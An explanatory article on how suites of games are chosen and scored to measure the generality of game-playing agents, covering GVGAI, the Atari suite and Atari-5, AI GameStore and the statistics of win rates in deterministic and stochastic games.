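# Measuring the generality of game-playing agents across a mixed suite of games

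## What is being measured, and why with many games?

A game-playing agent is a program that plays a game by choosing an action at each step. Such programs are among the oldest tests of artificial intelligence. Alan Turing proposed chess as a test and played it by working through a program's steps himself with pen and paper. For decades afterwards, most researchers worked on one game at a time. A game suite is a fixed or growing collection of games that the same agents all play. The organisers usually combine the results into one number for each agent, such as a win rate (the share of plays that the agent won) or a total of ranking points (which an agent earns for its place in each game). People read that number as a sign of general capability. Whether they are right depends on how the organisers chose and scored the games and what help the agents had.

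### From single games to many

From the early 2000s, researchers ran regular contests on games such as Super Mario Bros, StarCraft and Ms. Pac-Man. The entries mostly improved each year, but often through clever techniques specific to the game. The standard example is the Simulated Car Racing Competition. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, recalls that the leading entries in the first years used evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, to train a neural network that kept the car on the track. In later years, most of the best entrants wrote the steering rules by hand and used learning only for the shape of the track. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, also describe how the cars got faster over the contest's more than five years as the engineering became more game-specific.

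A score in one known game reflects both the quality of the method and the programmer's knowledge of the game, and nothing limits how much of that knowledge goes into the agent. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues suggest in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* that the winner of one single-game contest would probably do no better than chance in another, even if both used the same interface. They did not test this conjecture, and they were organising a rival kind of contest that used many games. The car-racing record does support the weaker point that better results in one game need not come from better general methods. Single-game research can still produce general methods. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges actions by simulating many possible continuations, came out of work on Go and later became a leading method in contests with many games.

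The theoretical case for using many games rests on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as, roughly, an agent's average performance over all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. Nobody can test an agent on every problem, so a suite uses a small sample of them. Three projects chose their samples in different ways.

The International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes its goal as to build systems that learn to play a wide variety of games from the rules alone. Developers do not know the games in advance. At the start of a match, each agent receives the rules as logical sentences and has to work out for itself how to play well. The games are finite and involve no chance, and most are board games or variants of them. Agents have at least a second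 for each move.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) instead used existing video games. It connected agents to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. In every game, the agent receives the screen image and the score, and responds with one of 18 joystick actions. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games varied enough to support a claim of generality and interesting enough to represent problems that arise in practice. They also wanted an independent party to have made the games, because researchers who write their own tests may favour their own methods. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives much the same reasons. In the first experiments, learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random button-pressing, in 40 of 55 games, but no single method did well in all of them.

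Togelius objects that the set of Atari games is finite and public, so developers can tune an agent to the games it will face. Bellemare and colleagues had asked researchers to tune on a few games and then test once on others, but that safeguard works only if each researcher follows the rule.

In *General Video Game Playing*, Levine, Congdon and colleagues proposed a contest that would extend the idea of unseen games to arcade games, and the first General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition followed in 2014. Its organisers wrote 30 small games. They published ten, let entrants test their agents on another ten without seeing the games, and kept the last ten back for the final ranking. By July 2019 the collection had grown to 140 single-player and 60 two-player games. The first contest's games were new, but the five people who ran it had designed them all, so GVGAI lacked the independence that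 had made Atari games attractive.

### One play of Aliens

A GVGAI game consists of text files in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), with one file for the rules and one for each level, or starting layout. There are usually five levels. Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, needs only 37 lines of rules, which Perez-Liebana explains block by block in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*.

The opening block lists the objects and how they behave. The player's ship moves left and right and can have only one shot in the air at a time. Aliens travel sideways and have a 1 per cent chance of dropping a bomb each time they act. A portal releases 20 aliens, one every 16 steps in easier levels and one every 12 in harder ones.

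The collision rules come next. Under the line `alien sam > killSprite scoreChange=2`, when the player's shot (`sam`) hits an alien, the alien disappears and the player gains two points. The order of the names matters because this effect removes the object named first, as Hu, Zhao and Liu (2024) point out in *Game Generation via Large Language Models*. Under two further lines, the player loses when the ship is gone and wins when no portals or aliens remain. The rest of the file matches characters to objects, so a level is just eleven rows of characters, with a 1 or a 2 for a portal, zeros for the protective bases and an A for the ship. A slow portal needs about 300 steps to release its aliens, so no agent can win a level with one any sooner.

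The agent is not given the rules or the conditions for winning. At each step it receives the current state: the score, the step count, the available actions, its own position and resources, and the positions of the other objects, each with a type number and a broad category such as "static" or "portal". It also receives a history of collisions. In Aliens, the rule file marks the portals that enemies come from as hidden, so the agent's observations do not include them.

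The agent does have a forward model, a simulator that lets it try out actions before committing to one. The agent copies the current state, applies an action to the copy, checks what has changed and continues from there for as long as time allows. If a simulated shot raises the score by two, the agent has a reason to shoot, even though nobody has told it that aliens are enemies. But the simulator returns only one of the possible next states. A bomb that did not fall in the simulation may fall in the game, and an agent that relies on a single simulation can walk into it.

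The agent has one second to prepare and then 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the ship does nothing for that step, and if it takes longer, the organisers disqualify the agent from that play. A play that runs past 2,000 steps counts as a loss, so the decisions in one play take at most about 80 seconds. Each play produces a win or a loss, a score and a time. In 2014 the organisers ranked agents on each game by number of wins, broke ties by score and then time, and awarded points by rank. Each agent made 500 plays, ten on each of the five levels of ten games.

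### Planning and learning

These conditions belong to the planning track, the older and busier of GVGAI's two tracks for game-playing agents. The learning track, which ran in 2017 and 2018, provides no forward model, so the agent has to learn what its actions do by playing. In 2017 the agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game before it played the other two levels ten times each. In 2018 the organisers published the three games and two levels of each, allowed unlimited training beforehand and 100 milliseconds per action, and tested agents on three secret levels. The 2018 learning track therefore measured how well agents coped with new levels of known games, whereas the planning track measures how well they cope with new games.

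The two tracks also produce very different scores. Perez-Liebana and colleagues include a 2018 comparison of learning entries with OLETS, the tree-search agent that had won the first planning contest, running with its forward model. On the three secret levels of the first game, OLETS scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1, while the top-ranked learning entry scored −2, 1 and −1. There were only two entries that year, both from the same group, so the gap is poor evidence about learning methods in general, but it does show why results should be reported with their track.

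### A shooter and a puzzle

Sokoban comes from the same published set as Aliens but makes almost opposite demands. The agent pushes boxes around a grid until they have all fallen into holes, and loses if the timer runs out first. There are no enemies or chance events, and the agent can only move in four directions. Waiting does no harm except to use up time. But a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can lose a level long before the loss shows in the score. In Aliens, a useful shot raises the score within a few steps. The basic tree-search agent that comes with GVGAI, sample MCTS, simulates random play to a depth of ten moves, which is often enough to find a target but seldom to solve a puzzle.

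*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested older GVGAI agents and language models on six of the games. The table gives win rates in per cent for four of these agents, and the last column gives each agent's unweighted mean across the six games.

| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
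| Sample MCTS | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |

Both search agents won every play of Aliens and fewer than half their plays of Sokoban. DeepSeek-r3.2 won far less often than they did on Aliens but more often on Sokoban. These differences can't be attributed to the algorithms alone, because the language models received the rules in plain words but had no forward model, while the search agents had the forward model but no rules. The samples are also small, with each language model making only 25 plays per game, so one play changes a win rate by four percentage points. Stronger language models have appeared since. Even so, a suite of shooters would rank these agents differently from a suite of puzzles.

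### Three claims behind one number

Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016), in *General Video Game AI*, report that the winners of the GVGAI contests up to then had won about 50 per cent of their games on average. A good average does not imply that an agent is good on most games or that it will be good on new ones, although a headline number of this kind can suggest both.

Sample MCTS shows how one game can raise an agent's mean. Its mean in the table is 32 per cent, but more than half of that comes from Aliens, the only game it wins more often than it loses. Over the other five games its mean is 18 per cent. Two agents can also have the same mean and usually win the same number of games, yet be good at different ones. OLETS and Gemini-3-flash both have a mean of 54 per cent, and each wins more than half its plays in four of the six games. But OLETS copes with Boulderdash, a digging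 game with falling rocks and enemies, and mostly fails at Sokoban, while Gemini-3-flash does well at Sokoban and never wins Boulderdash.

An agent's average score on test games supports a prediction about new games only if the developers did not tune the agent to the test games and the test games resemble the new ones. Hidden test sets guard against tuning. In 2014 OLETS won 40 of 50 plays on the ten published games and 256 of 500 on the ten secret ones, and only the second result is evidence about unseen games. Resemblance is harder to ensure. Perez and colleagues assigned the 30 games to the three sets by hand to spread their features evenly, and entrants could already have met every feature in the final set. A good result on that set is therefore evidence about similar small arcade games, but much weaker evidence about board games or three-dimensional games.

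An agent's win rate can drop sharply on different levels even when the rules stay the same. Gemini-3-flash wins 68 per cent of the time on the Sokoban levels that come with GVGAI, but 4 per cent on RealSokoban, whose human-designed levels tend to need longer plans.

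## How is a varied suite of games put together?

The choice of games partly determines a suite's results. Designers have four main ways to choose them. They can aim for a balanced mix of rules, look at how earlier agents did on each game, calculate how well each game separates agents, or take games that people already play.

### Balancing the rules

Perez and colleagues, who organised the first GVGAI contest, balanced the rules across its 30 games. For each game, they noted how the player scores, whether there are friendly or hostile characters, whether the player can pick things up, how the game ends and which actions are available.

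The games have three types of scoring system. Frogs, a version of Frogger, gives one point for reaching the exit and nothing before that. Aliens gives points for every kill. Eggomania gives one point for each egg the player saves and 100 for killing the chicken that drops them. An agent can therefore save eggs competently for a whole game and still score far less than one that shoots the chicken.

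The table below shows how evenly the scoring systems and actions are spread across their three sets of games, based on counts from their list. "Use" is an extra action, such as shooting, whose effect depends on the game.

| Number of games with | Published set | Validation set | Final test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in small steps | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Points only for winning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Small steps and one large reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |
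| Movement only | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Movement in four directions and "use" | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Left, right and "use" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scoring systems are spread fairly evenly between the published and final games, although the organisers kept games with one large reward out of the published set to see whether agents would find such a reward anyway. The actions are spread less evenly. Four of the ten published games have a "use" action, compared with seven of the ten final games, so an agent tuned on the published games got less practice with "use" than it needed for the final ranking.

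A bigger weakness is that two games can share a feature but require opposite behaviour from the player. Whackamole and Sokoban both count as games with a timeout, but the player wins when the timer runs out in Whackamole and loses in Sokoban. Touching other characters is the aim in Infection and fatal in Portals.

In *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2016), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether features of this kind predict how agents perform. They took the rule files of 49 GVGAI games and extracted 14 features, such as whether the player can die and what share of the objects is harmful. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the games into four groups by these features. Separately, they had 23 agents play each game 25 times and sorted the games into four groups by how often each agent won.

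The two groupings agreed on only 20 of the 49 games (40.8 per cent). They should have agreed on more if the features captured what makes a game hard, and for which agents. Two unrelated groupings with these group sizes, matched from largest to smallest, would agree on about 15 games by chance. Bontrager and colleagues also tried to predict a game's results group from its features with a decision tree, but gave up because the tree seemed to be overfitting to individual games. Other features might work better, but a designer who balanced a suite using these 14 could still favour one kind of agent.

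### Using past results

The groups based on results are easier to interpret. Almost every agent beat the seven easiest games, which include Aliens and Butterflies. Nearly all the agents found another 22 games hard, and no agent won a single play of four of them: Dig Dug, RealSokoban, Superman and RealPortals. Variants of Monte Carlo tree search did particularly well on another seven games, and the remaining 13 suited a different cluster of agents.

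In *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus*, Nelson ran a single agent, sample MCTS, on 62 GVGAI games with different amounts of computation and ranked the games by how often it won overall. The agent rarely won in more than half of the games, however much computation it had, and only about a dozen games separated its weaker versions from its stronger ones.

In *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017) picked 20 games by sampling from Nelson's ordering and Bontrager's clusters. Ten are deterministic, which means that the same actions from the same start always give the same result: Bait, Camel Race, Chase, Escape, Hungry Birds, Lemmings, Missile Command, Modality, Plaque Attack and Wait for Breakfast. The other ten are stochastic, which means that chance affects what follows an action: Aliens,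 Butterflies, Chopper, Crossfire, Dig Dug, Infection, Intersection, Roguelike, Sea Quest and Survive Zombies. Gaina, Lucas and Pérez-Liébana (2017) used the same set in *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing*. Reusing the set lets researchers compare new results with old ones.

Sources conflict on what the sampling balanced. The 2017 analysis describes Bontrager's clusters as groups of games with similar features. But *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) lists each game's cluster number, and the numbers match Bontrager's grouping by agents' results. The set therefore seems to be based on past results in two ways, and hardly at all on features.

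The 20-game set is also easier than the collection it came from. Bontrager and colleagues had clustered 49 games, including 17 of these 20. Their hard group contained 22 of the 49 games but only four of the 17. The group that suits Monte Carlo tree search contained only seven of the 49 but five of the 17. A mean win rate over the 20 games is therefore likely to be higher than over the whole collection, and the selection particularly favours tree-search agents.

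The even split between deterministic and stochastic games has another problem, which appears when one counts the features Gaina and colleagues list in the 2020 paper.

| Number of games with | Deterministic (10) | Stochastic (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent points | 4 | 9 |
| Hostile characters | 4 | 9 |
| A win that can require a precise sequence of actions | 5 | 1 |
| A place in Bontrager's easiest group | 0 | 3 |

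The stochastic half consists mostly of action games that award points often, while half of the deterministic games involve puzzles. If an agent does better on one half than on the other, randomness in the games may not be the reason. Gaina and colleagues warned in 2017 that a trend in either half might not hold for other games of the same type.

A selection based on past results also depends on which agents produced them. A game near the bottom of Nelson's list is hard for the sample MCTS agent, which looks ten moves ahead, but may be easy for an agent that plans further.

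### Measuring what a game adds

Sampling across levels of difficulty does not prevent two games from testing the same thing. Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, proposed a way to measure how much each game adds to a suite. They ran 27 agents on 108 GVGAI games and recorded 3,990,760 plays, an average of about 1,370 per agent per game. They then asked how well an observer could guess the agent from its average result on a game.

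Suppose the result came from agent 1. The probability that the observer attributes it to agent 2 is proportional to

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two agents' average results on the game, and σ₁ and σ₂ describe how much their results vary. The probability is high when the averages are close together or the results are noisy. The observer makes the same calculation for every agent, including agent 1 itself, and scales the values to add up to one. These probabilities form one row of a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true agent and a column for each guess.

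Take just two agents, A and B, which win 35 and 65 per cent of the time on some game, and let σ be 10 percentage points for each. The confusion matrix is then:

| True agent | Guess A | Guess B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before seeing a result, the observer has an even chance of guessing right, which is an uncertainty of one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no question can settle. Afterwards the uncertainty in each row is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.8 bits, so the game has supplied about 0.2 bits. This average reduction is the mutual information between the true agent and the guess, and Stephenson and colleagues use it as the game's information gain. With the same σ, the game would supply almost the full bit if the agents won 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and almost nothing if they won 49 and 50 per cent.

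Identifying one of 27 equally likely agents requires log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits, of information, which is the most any set of games can provide. The most informative single game, Freeway, provides 1.89 bits when the observer sees both win rate and score. Stephenson and colleagues then repeatedly added the game that provided the most information beyond those already chosen. Invest raised the total to 3.08 bits, Labyrinthdual to 3.82 and Tercio to 4.23, so four games provide almost 90% of the maximum. Ten games provide 4.68 bits.

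The method also tends to leave out games that are too similar to others in the suite. Intersection is the third most informative game on its own, but it did not make the final ten, probably because it plays much like Freeway and including both would add little information.

Invest shows how much a game's informativeness depends on the measure of success. No agent can win it, since every play ends when the player has spent too much money or run out of time. All 27 agents therefore have a win rate of zero, and so does the information gain by win rate. But their scores differ widely, and by score Invest is the most informative of all 108 games, at 1.62 bits. In a suite that reports only the mean win rate, Invest would lower the agents' means without changing their order. In the GVGAI ranking, where score breaks ties between agents with equal wins, it would separate them as well as any other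 game.

The calculation of the totals assumes that the noise in an agent's score is independent of the noise in its win rate. Stephenson and colleagues accept that the two are probably related, which would make the combined figures somewhat too high. Adding the best game at each step may also not find the best set of ten.

A more basic limit is that the selection depends on the agents. A game that all of them lose with similar scores supplies no information, however important the skill it requires, and would drop out of the suite even though researchers might want it as a target. Stephenson and colleagues say that it makes no sense to look for a "true" set of most informative games, and they recommend their subset for early experiments, followed by a larger test. The measure also does not depend on which agents do better, so a game that the generally weaker agents win would score as highly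 as one they lose, as long as the results are far apart. Item response theory, a method borrowed from educational testing, addresses the separate question of how well a game measures ability.

### How far the choice of games decides the winner

Stephenson and colleagues also calculated how strongly agents' results correlate between each pair of games. By win rate, most pairs are only weakly correlated. The main exceptions are three clusters made up mostly of puzzle games such as Sokoban and Zenpuzzle, where agents need to plan far ahead. Another cluster, which includes Invest and the very hard game Plants, correlates slightly negatively with the rest.

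Agents' scores on most GVGAI games correlate positively, because most of the games award points for progress. But three clusters of games award points only near the end, and scores on these games have a strong negative correlation with scores on all the other games.

With such a pattern, the choice of games can change which agent wins. Stephenson and colleagues report that they could select games that would put nearly any of the 27 agents first. They had to search for those selections using all the results, so an honest organiser is unlikely to produce an extreme one by accident. But a win on a subset is weak evidence of an agent's ability if the researchers chose the games after seeing the results. The finding also led Stephenson and colleagues to doubt that any subset can identify the best agent in general, since nobody knows whether the hundred or so GVGAI games represent all possible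 games. They settled for telling existing agents apart.

### Five games in place of 57

The standard Atari suite has 57 games, and testing a learning agent on all of them is expensive. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimate that one full run of Agent57, a DeepMind agent, would cost about $31,000 to $110,000 in rented computing. They looked for a small subset of games that would predict an agent's result on the full suite, rather than one that would tell agents apart.

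"Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games" selects five games whose scores predict an algorithm's median score over 57 games. It scales scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 100, and converts them to logarithms because some games produce scores many times larger than others. Using published results for 62 algorithms, the paper fits a weighted sum of five game scores to the median for each eligible combination of games, then keeps the combination that predicts best on algorithms left out of the fit. The selected games are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Predictions from these games typically fall within about 10 per cent of the true median.

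The choice of games matters more than their number. Name This Game alone predicts the median with an error of about 27 per cent. The seven games that DeepMind used to introduce its deep Q-network, an early learning agent for Atari, give an error of about 39 per cent even with the best weights. Pong is nearly useless as a predictor, probably because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score.

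A subset can work this well only because the 57 Atari games overlap considerably in what they test. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have very similar rules, have the most closely correlated scores of any pair. Ten well-chosen games account for 80 per cent of the variation in logarithmic scores across the whole suite. An agent that does well on all 57 games has therefore passed far fewer than 57 independent tests.

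Aitchison and colleagues prove that no subset can preserve every difference between agents. If two agents score the same on all the chosen games but one is better on a game left out, they get the same subset score. By giving no game a negative weight, a designer can guarantee that an agent at least as good as another on every game never gets a lower score.

Real agents are seldom better or worse at every game, so a subset of games can rank them differently from the full suite. Aitchison and colleagues applied Atari-5 to a later paper that compared four algorithms. The predicted medians were 12.6 to 26 per cent too low, and the order of one pair was reversed. On the full suite, IQN had a median of 129 and C51 had 109, but Atari-5 predicted 95 for IQN and 96 for C51. The later paper's main conclusion would still have held.

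Atari-5 is weakest on games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns any reward. Many algorithms do no better than random play on these games, so their scores there help little in estimating the median. Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers to test such games separately. The advice matters for measuring generality, because a good estimate of the median can leave out an agent's worst games, which are what make its success uneven.

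### Taking games that people play

All these selections start from an existing collection. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead propose that a test of general intelligence should draw on every game that people could design and other people would enjoy. They argue that people invent games to practise the skills they need in life, so games taken together cover nearly everything human intelligence does.

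To approximate this, Ying and colleagues took the top 100 games in each of five categories in 15 countries from Apple's App Store, and the top 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games. They report 7,500 games, which equals the number of places in the App Store charts alone, although a game that is popular in several countries would fill several of those places. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to select the games that suited a short test, which left 100. Each game had to be playable within a few minutes, possible to rewrite in JavaScript, easy to score and playable without specialised knowledge such as the rules of poker.

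Copyright and technical differences made it impractical to use the original games, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote a new version of each from a description. Every version runs in a browser, uses only the keyboard, can be paused and has several levels. Automated tests caught bugs, and the researchers then played each game and asked for changes an average of 4.7 times per game. The process took about half an hour per game. Ying and colleagues also asked people to compare clips. Participants rated the mechanics of the new versions 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the source game, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

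The human baseline comes from 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes, so each game's median is based on about ten or eleven first-time players. Seven models played each game three times. The software paused the game every second while the model chose its next actions, and the models needed at least 12 times as long as the human players. The best model averaged 8.5 per cent of the human median across all 100 games. The models scored below 1 per cent of the human median on 30 to 40 per cent of the games.

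These results cover models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Ying and colleagues did not test the later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses. The method of building the suite should stay useful longer than the scores, because new games keep entering the charts. Ying and colleagues also keep 90 of the 100 games private, which makes it harder to tune a model to them.

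The weak point is the filtering, because a game that takes a few minutes and needs only a few keys is unlikely to require much memory or a long plan. Three annotators rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of seven abilities. The average is 2.2 for visual processing, but only 0.95 for planning, 0.5 for learning hidden rules and 0.2 for memory. Ying and colleagues found that models struggled most with the last three abilities, which few games in the suite test hard. They acknowledge that the first 100 games are mainly casual and cover a limited part of the range they have in mind.

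The ten public games also differ somewhat from the full set. They average 2.2 for planning, more than twice the full set's figure, so a developer who used them to prepare would get a misleading idea of what the private games demand. Ying and colleagues nevertheless consider the public games representative, and the models' scores are similar on both sets.

### What a suite is a sample of

Some collections are far larger than these. For *PuzzleJAX*, Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 26,000 files written in PuzzleScript, a language for grid-based puzzle games that Stephen Lavelle released in 2013. Many of the files are successive versions of the same game. Keeping only the latest version of each left more than 8,000 games, and they report that the benchmark itself has over 2,500. To check their faster copy of the game engine, they used search to find solutions in the original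 engine, then replayed the moves in the copy. The outcome was the same for most games.

A large collection can still lack variety. Nearly all PuzzleScript games are single-player puzzles with few possible actions and little or no hidden information. These conditions suit search, and in the first experiments simple search did surprisingly well against reinforcement learning and language models. Researchers also rarely use every game they have collected. Earle and colleagues used a selection of 15 games for some of their experiments, so they still had to choose a small, fair sample.

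Ludii describes more than a thousand games in a common language, most of them board games. In *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) used it to build a dataset of how different versions of Monte-Carlo tree search perform. They point out that after almost two decades of improvements to the method, researchers still can't say well which version suits which game. At least for board games, a collection this large allows a much better test of whether a game's features predict results than Bontrager's 49 games did.

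Each suite supports conclusions about the kind of games it came from. The GVGAI corpus represents games that a fairly small group of researchers and contributors chose to write in VGDL. The Atari suite represents commercial games for one console, AI GameStore represents short and popular casual games, and PuzzleJAX represents puzzles that people made and shared online. None of these suites, however large, is a sample of all games.

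One could try to avoid relying on human taste by generating games at random. In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues compared 400 randomly generated VGDL games with 18 that people had designed. On the designed games, the Monte Carlo tree search agent won 25 per cent of its plays, while an agent that chose its actions at random won 6 per cent. On the random games, the same agents won 28 and 21 per cent, and an agent that did nothing won 18 per cent. Skill made little difference on the random games because their rules seldom combined to form a task.

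These figures cover only the 65 random games that remained after Nielsen and colleagues removed those that ran too slowly or on which no agent scored. An unfiltered sample would probably separate the agents even less. Ying and colleagues argue similarly for using only games that people would want to play, since most games that a computer could run would never interest anyone. The drawback is that "general" then means general across human games, and a suite's designers still have to decide which of those to include.

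## What does a win rate mean in deterministic and stochastic games?

Once the organisers have fixed the games, each agent plays every one of them several times. Its win rate on a single game g is

p_g = w_g / n_g

where w_g is the number of plays it won and n_g is the number it made. The suite average is the mean of these rates over all the games. One can also pool the plays, dividing all the wins by all the plays, but then each game counts in proportion to how often the agent played it. If an agent wins 90 of 100 plays of a shooter and 1 of 10 plays of a puzzle, its suite average is 50 per cent and its pooled rate is 83 per cent. Apart from coincidences, the two figures agree only when every game gets the same number of plays. In the 2014 GVGAI contest each secret game got 50 plays, so the winner's 256 wins in 500 come to 51.2 per cent either way.

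In some suites, the win rate is the share of games beaten rather than the share of plays won. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games with text-based observations, reports how many games a model beat. A Gemini model beat 18, a win rate of 26 per cent.

### How far chance can move a win rate

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of winning each play, and the plays are independent. Over n plays, its measured win rate then has a standard error of

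√(p(1 − p) / n)

When an agent's true win rate is 50 per cent, the standard error of its measured rate is 10 percentage points for 25 plays, about 7 for 50 and 5 for 100. The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. Comparing two agents is less certain because both measured rates vary. If each agent plays 100 times and both true rates are near 50 per cent, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points on one game could easily be due to chance.

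The formula is unreliable when the win rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. If an agent loses every game, the estimated error is zero, although the agent might still win a later one. The Wilson interval works better in such cases because it contains the values of p under which the observed result would not be too unlikely. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test of cheap language models on a new strategy game, a small Llama model won 2 of 50 games against a player that moved at random. An interval of two standard errors either side of 4 per cent would run from about −1.5 to 9.5 per cent, which includes impossible negative win rates. The Wilson interval runs from 1.1 to 13.5 per cent.

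The same model lost 30 games and drew 18. If a draw counted as half a win, as in chess, its result would be 22 per cent instead of 4. A win rate for a game that allows draws therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers counted draws.

### Which plays count as new evidence

Results vary for three reasons. The game may involve chance, such as whether an alien drops a bomb. The agent may also use randomness, as when tree search simulates random moves or an evolutionary agent makes random changes to its plans. Finally, results depend on which levels and games the designers picked. Repeated plays average out the chance in the game and the agent, but they don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of levels and games.

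A deterministic agent playing a deterministic game makes the same moves on a level every time and gets the same result. Playing each of five levels ten times therefore gives only five observations, each repeated ten times, and the win rate can only be a multiple of 20 per cent. This win rate is exact for those five levels, but as an estimate for other levels of the same game it has a standard error of about 22 percentage points at p = 0.5, not the 7 points that the formula gives for 50 plays.

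Few GVGAI agents are fully deterministic. Even an agent with no randomness of its own may act differently from one play to the next, because the number of simulations it completes in 40 milliseconds depends on how busy the computer is. Gaina and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2017 analysis of evolutionary agents by allowing a fixed number of forward-model calls per step instead of a fixed time.

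An agent with some randomness can still have nearly fixed results on each level. Suppose it almost always wins two of a game's five levels and almost always loses the other three. Its win rate will be close to 40 per cent whether it plays 50 times or 5,000. The formula overstates how much the result would change if the agent played the same levels again, and understates how much it would change on new ones.

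### Why more plays cannot replace more games

The choice of games matters in the same way, and usually more. A 2017 study of population seeding by Gaina and colleagues reports the results needed to compare the two sources of error on the 20-game set. Its baseline agent uses rolling horizon evolution. At each step, the agent generates one or more sequences of actions, simulates them with the forward model, varies them and keeps the better ones. It plays the first action of the best sequence and then starts again. The smallest version keeps a single sequence of six actions.

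This agent played each game 100 times. It won 98 per cent of its plays of Infection but never won Crossfire, Dig Dug, Lemmings or Roguelike, and its average win rate over the 20 games was 30.9 per cent. The standard errors for the individual games combine to a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points in that average, which is roughly how much the average would change if the agent played the same games again.

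The win rates have a standard deviation of 33.7 points across the games. If the 20 games were a random sample from a larger collection, their average win rate would estimate the average for the whole collection with a standard error of 33.7/√20, or about 7.5 points. Unlimited plays of the same 20 games would reduce this error only from 7.53 to 7.50 points.

The two parts fit into one formula:

error² = B/G + W/(G × n)

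B is the variance of the true win rates between games, W is the average within-game variance, p(1 − p), G is the number of games and n is the number of plays of each game. More plays per game shrink only the second term, while more games shrink both. With this agent's values, 500 plays give an error of about 10.7 points when spread evenly over ten games and about 3.7 points when spread evenly over 100.

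If the 2014 winner's results varied as much between games, its 51.2 per cent win rate on ten secret games would estimate its win rate on similar games with a standard error of more than 10 points. Treating the 500 plays as independent would give 2.2 points. These figures are rough because the designers of both sets chose their games deliberately, and a set chosen this way can represent the whole collection less well than a random one.

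Comparisons between agents on the same games are more precise, since a hard game lowers both averages. Their precision depends on how much the difference between the agents varies from game to game. When Gaina and colleagues started the evolution from a sequence that tree search had recommended, the average win rate rose from 30.9 to 40.5 per cent. The error in this 9.6-point gain is about 0.9 points from the plays and 4.5 from the choice of games. One game, Chopper, accounts for 3.7 points of the gain, as its win rate rose from 26 to 100 per cent. On Escape and Wait for Breakfast, the new version did worse. It was almost certainly better on average over these 20 games, but the evidence that it would be better on others is much weaker.

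### Winning with a fixed sequence of actions

In a deterministic game, a sequence of actions that wins a level once will always win it, so an agent can win without reacting to anything. The Atari suite had this weakness from the start because the original console had no source of random numbers and the emulator began each game in the same state.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrated the problem with an agent called the Brute. The Brute records the sequences of actions it has tried and the scores they led to, follows the best sequence so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It uses the screen only as part of the record and learns nothing that would carry over to a slightly different situation. In an earlier experiment, it still outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

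The paper proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, the emulator has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action takes effect within two steps about 94 per cent of the time if the agent keeps choosing it. But a plan with 20 changes of action that must each happen on exactly the right step has only a 0.3 per cent chance of running as intended.

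The table gives average scores for the Brute and the deep Q-network (DQN) after training on 50 million frames with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
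| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

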